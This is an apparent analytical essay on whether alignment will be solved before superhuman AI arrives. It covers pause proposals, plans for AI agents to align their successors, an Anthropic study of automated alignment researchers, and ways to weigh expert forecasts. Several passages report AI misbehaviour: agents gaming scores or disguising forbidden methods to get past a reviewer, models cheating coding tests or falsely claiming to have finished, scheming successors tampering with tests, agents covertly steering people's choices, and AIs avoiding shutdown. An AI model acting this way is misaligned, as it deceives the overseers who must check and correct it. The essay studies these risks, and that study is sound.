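| Person or company | Date | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 4 years | Solve alignment for superintelligent AI |
| Yudkowsky | 2023 | More than 6 months | Catch up with AI capability |
| Irving | August 2026 | At least a few months | Pause just before training a particularly dangerous model |
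| Amodei | September 2026 | 1 or 2 extra years | Greatly reduce the risk before models reach critical capabilities |
| Muehlhauser | Undated | Several decades | Complete the safety work |

These figures measure different things, so comparing them directly would exaggerate the disagreement between Amodei and the others, though a large disagreement would remain. OpenAI's four years and Muehlhauser's decades are estimates of how long a whole research programme would take. Soares wrote in 2022 of research that might take decades. Yudkowsky gave only a minimum, in response to a proposed six-month moratorium. He thought humanity was much too far behind for six months to be enough. Amodei's year or two is extra time on top of whatever is left, and he says it would reduce the risk, not that it would finish the work.

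Irving has also said that if people stopped training new models for ten years, they would keep finding better ways to use the existing ones. He meant that the economy could stand a long pause, and wasn't estimating how long alignment would take. In the same interview, he said the right time to slow down was now or in the past.

The two most recent pessimists think little time remains. In August 2026 Irving thought superintelligence would most likely arrive in two to three years, though he hoped it would take longer. In November Christiano put the chance that it would arrive within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. On Irving's timetable, a four-year programme started in August 2026 would finish one to two years after superintelligence arrived, even if it met its deadline.

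Some people ask for effort more than time. Transformer quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as writing that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. According to Zvi, Christiano wants companies to pause work on better frontier algorithms until their security and alignment are ready for the next step, rather than for a fixed period. This avoids false precision about dates, but somebody would still have to decide when alignment was ready.

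Christiano includes security among his conditions because a pause without it could make matters worse. If a company stops work on a dangerous model and somebody steals it, the thief can keep developing it. Zvi thinks the company would then be in a close race with a less careful rival and would lose much of its freedom to wait.

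## Whether AI systems could solve alignment in time

Leike's plan, like OpenAI's in 2023, is to align an AI that is good enough at research and have it solve the rest of the alignment problem. If the plan works, the date alignment is solved will depend less on how fast humans do research than on when such an AI exists and whether anyone can trust its results.

### Each model aligns the next

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets out the plan in detail before criticising it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, wrote it at the UK's AI Security Institute.

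1. People build an AI research agent, Agent 0, and satisfy themselves that it isn't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden aim.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align a somewhat more capable Agent 1.
3. Together they estimate, from all the evidence, the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming.
4. If the estimate is good enough, the company puts Agent 1 to work, and it helps to align Agent 2.

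People do a smaller share of the work in each round, and the rounds continue up to superintelligence. Proponents hope that if each step in capability is small, each agent will be able to do the extra research needed to align the next one.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith argues for aiming to build an AI that safely does alignment research as well as the top human experts. This can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, he argues, since anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build such an AI. He expects it to be much easier. He used to judge the difficulty of alignment by imagining people doing all the work, and now thinks that was the wrong way to judge it. He also expects such an AI to be possible in time, because a system capable of taking control from humans would probably also be capable of top-level alignment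 research.

In every round, the agents' research must be checked by someone who can evaluate it and doesn't share the agents' errors. Alignment research must also speed up at least as much as capability research. Small risks add up over many rounds. If each round has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row go well is about 60%.

### One tool that moves both dates

An AI that can do alignment research can almost certainly do capability research as well, so using it would bring both superhuman AI and a solution to alignment closer. In Carlsmith's worst case, AI greatly accelerates capability research while safety work still depends on a small number of slow humans.

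The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, at today's pace, superhuman AI needs six more years of research and alignment needs nine.

| Help from AI | Capability speed-up | Alignment speed-up | Superhuman AI after | Alignment solved after | Alignment is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 1× | 6 years | 9 years | 3 years late |
| Equal | 3× | 3× | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year late |
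| More for capability | 3× | 1.5× | 2 years | 6 years | 4 years late |
| More for alignment | 3× | 6× | 2 years | 1.5 years | 6 months early |

If AI triples the speed of both alignment and capability research, the delay between superhuman AI and solved alignment falls from three years to one. But if capability research continues at triple speed, it makes as much progress in that one year as it would have made in three. For both to finish together, alignment research has to speed up 4.5 times, because it started with one and a half times as much work left. Speeding up alignment research "at least as much" as capability research is enough only if alignment wasn't behind to begin with.

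AI help makes a pause more valuable. With equal help, holding back superhuman AI for one year lets alignment catch up, while without AI it would take three years. This assumes that researchers can keep using their existing AI during the pause. The greater value of a pause may be another reason for Amodei's interest in an extra year or two. Carlsmith also thinks extra time would remain extremely valuable after automation.

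Any work that only people can do limits the speed-up, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If human judgement makes up 30% of alignment research and AI can't accelerate it, even infinitely fast AI would make the research only 3.3 times faster, short of the 4.5 times needed. If the human share is 10%, AI has to do the rest about 7.4 times faster to reach that target. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic has already hit this limit in programming, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code.

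Leike is less worried about this limit. In *Alignment is not solved*, he expects automated engineering to let his team do far more even if research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, is hard to automate. Models could try many ideas, filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments several times. This should work well for results that people can confirm by repeating the experiment.

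### Anthropic's August 2026 study

A central question in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) is whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it helps AI developers. In the related *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers on that one problem.

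The August study covers more ground. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten separate faults to reduce:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- obeying harmful requests in disguise
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
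- exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- hiding uncertainty

On Anthropic's blog, the study has the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model. The rules forbade using benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

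Three to five public benchmarks measured each fault. The score on each is the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training covered:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which rewards improvement on every benchmark. Closing 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 32%, while closing 90% on one and nothing on the other gives zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions didn't count.

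The agents succeeded on all ten faults. Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. In every case the top method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always helped in Petri, a tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

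For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the best methods the agents found closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20%.

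Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero, which isn't very surprising for untested ideas. The study suggests a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, AI finds promising methods, and people refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

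Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well, so the agents may not need an expert's guidance on problems of this kind.

### From ten benchmarks to a superhuman system

In the main experiments, a frontier model corrected much weaker ones. The plan for superintelligence requires weaker models to correct stronger ones, and Chen and colleagues made an early attempt at this. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap on Petri, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging, but the unfinished version had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the Petri score directly, whereas Petri was an independent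 check in the main experiments.

People also already knew how to measure the ten faults. A new or very rare fault has no benchmark for agents to improve on. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where Hubinger expects the worst problems to arise.

Speed may not carry over to harder problems either. Some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. If each attempt took two days to test, five agents would complete five attempts in that time. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. That would resemble the third row of the speed-up table, in which the use of AI means alignment arrives later relative to superhuman AI.

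The researchers also detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might raise its score. Others imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of the reported methods came from an attempt in which the monitor found cheating.

But the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it could have shared their blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

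### Errors that pass review

Bowkis and colleagues think the plan could end in catastrophe even if no agent deliberately sabotages anything. If the agents fail to find a way to align their successor, people know not to deploy it. Research that looks convincing but is wrong is more dangerous, because it could lead people to deploy a misaligned successor.

They expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training on human approval, like penalizing cheating, leaves behind whatever people fail to notice. An AI may make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. The volume of AI research also leaves reviewers less time for each result. Company figures cited in the paper show that current models can misreport their work under pressure. When a coding task was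 impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but that may change as the tasks get harder to check.

The evidence can mislead even if every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each test whether the next agent is scheming, and each test has a 30% chance of missing a scheming agent. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and all of them fail if the theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten miss a scheming agent is at least 10%. Agents with the same training are likely to share such assumptions, and a reviewer may not know which ones.

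In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to drop the idea. In alignment, researchers might not discover the mistake until a misaligned AI has been released.

Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people can't check, but nobody can directly confirm that it has. Developers could also use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, have no satisfactory way to combine the answers when their uncertainties overlap.

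### The case for trying anyway

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, largely because some of it is much easier to evaluate. The easiest to evaluate is research that improves a number, such as a benchmark score. Ordinary experiments are harder because people have to interpret the results, though they can also test them further. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as working out a strategy or deciding whether the evidence for a model's safety is adequate, because people can only think and argue about it and often still disagree.

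His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use a lot of it to find better ways of checking the conceptual work. For instance, developers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then use the model, with various methods of oversight, to try to reproduce those results. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them.

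He is somewhat reassured that capability researchers have similar problems. Models cheat on coding tasks and flatter people who ask them for advice, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these problems. Until they do, the problems should slow capability research too. But a mistake in capability research may lead to nothing worse than a failed training run.

The August study only partly supports Carlsmith's plan, because improving benchmark scores is the easiest of his three kinds of research. He agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that someone must eventually combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement about safety. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this, without major conceptual advances, for an AI about as good as the best human researchers. The case against the plan is strongest for later rounds, when agents invent the measures and write the safety assessments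 themselves.

In April 2025 he also thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. Pistillo and colleagues have since reported that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish production models from "Hacker-Opus", which researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. This makes a good result on those tests less reassuring, though it doesn't show that production models are misaligned.

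### What companies already hand over

Pistillo and colleagues call the process by which companies pass AI research to AI agents "handoff". It covers doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. The forecast that the handoff will be complete in 2027 or 2028 is based on an OpenAI post and a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The companies don't claim to have solved alignment first. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". Anthropic has warned that misalignment "could compound as the models build their successors". Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle, in which a misaligned agent influences the training of its successor or tampers with the tests, and the company then gives that successor the same work. They think there is a significant chance that a company will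 unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned agent, but they don't estimate the probability.

People already review very little of what AI systems do. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts. A small sample can be enough if the filters pick out the right cases, but Anthropic says it did not extensively test the AI summaries or the human review that follow the first filter.

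It is also unclear how well AI or human reviewers would do. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reviewed past bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and found that an AI reviewer would have stopped about a third of them. In a separate trial, experimenters secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and people advised by those agents chose it 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, but the result suggests that human approval of a decision may be a weak safeguard.

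### How much research AI now does

Pistillo and colleagues collect the most recent measurements, nearly all of which come from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Date | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | November 2026 | Over 90% | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development "led" by Claude | August 2026 | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
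| Workdays of AI effort per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | November 2026 | 5.7 | OpenAI |
| Rate of improvement of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks | October 2026 | About twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, with access to Anthropic |

Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve it. The figures for code and workdays measure activity, which may grow much faster than useful research. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself thought its staff had somewhat overestimated their productivity gains, because developers tend to overrate the help they get from AI. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic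 framed the questions.

METR's measurement is the best evidence of faster progress, but it concerns capability, and none of the figures in the table shows how much AI has sped up alignment research. The ratio of the two speed-ups, which decides the outcome in the invented example, is therefore unknown. METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that check was dropped partway through the assessment.

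AI research still depends on people. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of AI research and development that the company has measured. People still set the broad direction and make the major decisions about training and release. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. However, AI could already lead every task in a particular line of research without this being visible in the averages. The waiting time also gives companies a reason to remove people from the process.

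Computing power is another limit. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate from a September 2026 interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown that all the world's most brilliant people, given a hundredth of a leading company's computing power, would probably make less progress than that company does today. If experiments limit progress, millions of automated researchers will help most in fields where experiments need little computing power. Carlsmith thinks this often favours alignment, though the advantage could disappear if researchers have to repeat the compute-intensive early stages of training to find out which methods produce a trustworthy model.

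## How to weigh the judgements

Most people who need a view on the two dates can't check the research themselves. A minister deciding whether to support a slowdown can't tell from the technical papers whether Leike or Irving is right about supervising superhuman AI, but she can still ask how far to trust each of them, and on which questions.

### Tests a layperson can apply

How should a layperson choose between experts who contradict each other? Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats this as a problem for philosophy as well as for daily life, and names five kinds of evidence:

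- the experts' arguments, including how well each answers the other
- whether further experts agree
- how people who assess expertise rate them, for example through degrees and prizes
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

An expert's track record helps people judge the expert even if they can't follow the reasoning. For example, someone who knows no astronomy can check whether a predicted eclipse happens. Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if the additional experts are only repeating the first.

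The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had studied different sides of expert judgement, Kahneman its errors and Klein the good decisions that fire commanders make in seconds. In 2009 they agreed that an expert's intuition is worth trusting only if the subject is regular enough to predict and the expert has had long practice with feedback. In 1992 James Shanteau compared professions and found that weather forecasters and chess masters tend to judge well, while stockbrokers and parole officers tend to judge badly. The good judges mostly have repetitive tasks that they can break into parts, and they find out whether they were right.

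Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, applied Shanteau's list to forecasts of when AI would arrive and concluded that these forecasts should be poor. The experts in their database of 95 predictions did contradict each other. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

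The theoretical argument doesn't depend on the spreadsheet, but it applies less well to capability forecasts than it did in 2012, because forecasters can now check short-range predictions against results every few months. The table shows how both sets of tests apply to each date.

| Test | When superhuman AI arrives | When alignment is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Largely about whether measured trends will continue | Largely about systems nobody has built |
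| Agreement | Dates decades apart | Wide disagreement, partly over what "solved" means |
| Appraisal by others | Prizes show knowledge of AI, not skill at forecasting | No accepted qualification |
| Interests | Companies gain from early dates | Companies gain from optimism, safety groups from concern |
| Track record | Some results one to three years ahead | One public deadline, which OpenAI abandoned |
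| Regularity and feedback | Fairly good for benchmarks, poor beyond them | Good for faults in current models, none for superhuman AI |
| Separable parts | Partly, such as computing power and algorithms | Disputed |

A person's predictions about next year's AI systems can deserve trust even if their predictions about when alignment will be solved deserve very little. Leike, for example, gets excellent feedback on how current Claude models behave, but none on whether his methods would work on a superintelligence.

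Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can use such tests to decide whom to believe, because it takes expertise to judge whether one expert has answered another. This seems right for the closest disputes, but a layperson can still notice when an expert has changed the subject or has a long record of predicting dates that turned out wrong.

### Interests, careers and shared sources

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against the common suspicion that AI companies warn about extinction to advertise their products, to distract from present harms, or to get governments to shut out smaller rivals. He says experts with no ties to the big companies are just as concerned. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. Kokotajlo left OpenAI although it could have cost him $2 million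 in shares. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

This is good evidence that most of the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* complains that few people considered that possibility in the autumn of 2026. It appeared in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to be about as important as the industrial revolution and no more.

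An AI company can raise money more easily if investors expect superhuman AI soon, and it keeps more freedom to build if the public expects alignment to be ready. Because of these financial interests, an employee's early date for superhuman AI deserves slightly less weight, and their doubts about alignment deserve slightly more. This reasoning fails if fear of AI helps companies sell it.

Safety researchers' careers and friendships are tied to the belief that AI is dangerous. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan and Kapoor say that giving a high estimate of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They add that people tend to become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that forecasters overlap heavily with the effective altruism movement, whose members worry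 about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why people might underestimate the danger, because they think anyone who wants to restrict AI must justify a high estimate. That may be a fair rule for political debate, but a reader who wants the best estimate needs to consider biases in both directions. Engineers have an obvious reason to believe that their work is harmless. Critics also have reputations at stake, and Narayanan and Kapoor named their newsletter after their thesis. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed for The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), suspects that some executives overestimate how well their fortunes and bunkers would protect them. She also thinks the people deciding how fast to develop AI don't bear most of the risk.

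Expertise in AI may also be the wrong expertise for part of the question. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees with Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, that most worried insiders know very little about the fields where they expect disaster to start. A machine-learning researcher who fears an engineered plague may know no virology. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists uncritically accept claims from the people who build AI and label everyone else "sceptics". Neither complaint shows that the builders are wrong about how AI systems will behave, which they know more about than most of their critics do.

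Public statements are biased toward early dates, because people who expect little to change soon rarely write books saying so. In a rough comparison of similar groups, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* found that survey dates were 0 to 23 years later than dates from public statements. Surveys are biased too, because researchers who are concerned about AI may be more likely to reply.

The number of experts on one side can also mislead, because people who read the same essays tend to make the same mistakes. If n experts are equally reliable, and c is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, then

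independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)·c)

If the correlation between experts' errors, c, is 0.2, a hundred experts provide about as much information as five independent ones, and a thousand provide barely more. Nobody has measured c for forecasts of alignment. It is probably well above zero, since the field is small and its members learned about the problem from a few writers. Sceptics who all rely on the same analogy with earlier technologies are also likely to err together.

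### Averaging five experts

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that alignment will be solved before superhuman AI arrives, and their answers are 5%, 30%, 60%, 90% and 99%. The simplest way to combine them is the mean, which is 57%. The median, the middle answer, is 60%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The five answers become odds of 0.053, 0.43, 1.5, 9 and 99. Their product is about 30, and the fifth root of 30 is 1.98. Dividing 1.98 by 2.98 converts this mean back to a probability of 66%.

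| Method | All five experts | Without the expert who said 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57% | 46% |
| Median | 60% | 45% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 66% | 43% |

With all five experts included, the choice of averaging method changes the answer by nine or ten points. Leaving out one expert changes it by 11 to 23 points, and takes it from above 50% to below 50% with every method. People who argue about how to average should probably spend more of that effort on whom to include. The choice of participants also mattered in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where people who had attended conferences on AGI largely determined the combined date.

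Extreme answers affect the geometric mean of odds more than the mean. If the fifth expert had said 99.9%, the mean would barely change, but the geometric mean of odds would rise from 66% to 76%. This is appropriate if the expert has strong evidence for such confidence, and bad otherwise. Shared sources also matter. If the experts who said 90% and 99% both relied on one colleague's work, a reader could average their odds and count the two as one opinion. The combined figure would then be 50%.

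Averaging the experts' estimates makes no sense if they answered different questions. The expert who said 99% might mean that current models will behave well, while the one who said 5% might mean that researchers will find a method that works for AI of any capability. In that case they may not disagree, and the average doesn't estimate the probability of either outcome.

More careful procedures help with some of this. In late 2025 Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions. The threshold for a catastrophe included a loss of more than $100 billion, so this isn't an estimate of the chance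 of extinction. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes only how precisely the study measured average opinion. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and aren't calibrated frequencies.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know why superforecasters and domain experts disagreed so much about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people investigated this question in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds.

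All 11 sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended some of them. Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

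The forecasters were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy close to nothing for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless wouldn't count, although it would under the AI Impacts question.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
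|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics hardly changed their estimates over two months of argument. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, which they could have learned without taking part.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of it. The participants and the research team suggested about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and shift people's estimates. For example, someone might put the risk at 25% and think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate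 rises to 29.7%. They expect to learn something either way, though the average of the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 25%.

One of the best cruxes for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, while the concerned group cared more about how alignment research went. It would be interesting to question the same people again after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

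The two groups differed most about the longer term. Both were confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

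Rosenberg and colleagues traced the gap partly to disagreement about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, which is close to a disagreement about the capability date. Participants also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, which is a question about alignment. They differed too on how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond, so two people could agree on both dates and still give very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

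These differences rested on general views about the world. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and were more willing to trust an argument with several steps. Evidence about AI may take a long time to change such beliefs.

The project was small and chose people because they disagreed, so it can't show how much ordinary researchers would converge. Opponents can agree on a good deal, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) with their best-known critics. The two sides agreed that AI will mostly behave like a normal, tool-like technology until strong AGI arrives, if it does, but they still disagreed about what comes after that.

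### Whether such probabilities deserve weight

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. In September 2026 they republished their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and added that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the earlier ones. They object to using these estimates to justify policy but not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

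Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only a few ways. An insurer can use past accidents by similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can estimate the danger from a giant asteroid that nobody has seen, because physics connects the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones. No comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least a hundred times a low estimate from the superforecasters. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found ordinary speculation. They concluded that such forecasters "aren't drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

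They argue that a good record on other questions doesn't solve the problem, because it can't reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure that the first would have the better score.

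That number is so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both predicted the same events, about 100,000 would be enough by similar reasoning, and if every event had a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. So the exaggeration is detectable in principle, but the few dozen resolved questions from the 2022 tournament are far too few.

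The remark about special knowledge applies better to that tournament than to Irving, who has seen oversight methods fail at first hand and knows things about alignment that a member of the public doesn't. But he can't show why his knowledge supports an estimate of 50% rather than 20%, and he doesn't claim to. Geoffrey Hinton is in a similar position. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and admitting that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

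Several replies accept that the numbers are rough but defend their use. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities work well alongside scenario planning and make people accountable, whereas someone who says "AI might be dangerous" can never be wrong. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that governments can set "speculative" risks aside as a separate category. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite evidence that, on some types of question, experts have beaten simple extrapolation even 25 years ahead, though with much less accuracy than over two years.

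Probably the best objection came from a reader of the original essay, who argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor shouldn't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe also depend on assumptions about government policy. A commenter on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, noted that some low estimates surely assume that governments will step in. Using such an estimate to argue against regulation would be circular, because it already depends on government action. Anyone quoting an estimate should say whether it assumes current policies, stricter ones or a halt to AI development.

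Harford describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, that tries to narrow the gap between familiar and unprecedented harms. In it, AI systems forecast disasters caused by AI that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. Smaller disasters will sometimes happen, so people can check those forecasts. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody knows whether small AI accidents predict large ones the way small asteroid impacts do, so a good record on small disasters would only partly support the forecasts of large ones.

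Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies more strongly to forecasts of when alignment will be solved than to forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive. They think people can usefully forecast milestones in AI capability if the definition is precise, although precise definitions are often too narrow to matter. In 2024, for example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in three subjects. Forecasting when alignment will be solved has all the difficulties of forecasting extinction, and there is also no agreed event that would show it had been solved. I'd treat a figure such as "60% that alignment comes first" as a summary of someone's attitude. It is informative when it changes, or when that person gives different figures for different policies, but on its own it is weak evidence about which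 will come first.

### Deferring to experts or trusting the arguments

Philosophers differ on how much people should change their minds when someone equally competent disagrees with them. David Christensen imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. They have been equally reliable in the past, but one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and take the other's answer about as seriously as their own. Thomas Kelly replies that this leaves out the calculation itself. If one friend added correctly, the evidence still supports that answer despite the other's mistake.

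The friends in the restaurant can compare dozens of earlier bills, but Yudkowsky and LeCun have no earlier superintelligences on which to compare their records. They also disagree about many related things, so neither is likely to accept that the other is equally reliable. Adam Elga, who thinks people should give their peers equal weight, made this point about abortion, where opponents usually disagree about many related moral questions. His principle then requires little compromise. Because this lets both sides largely keep their views, an outsider should be suspicious of anyone who counts only allies as peers.

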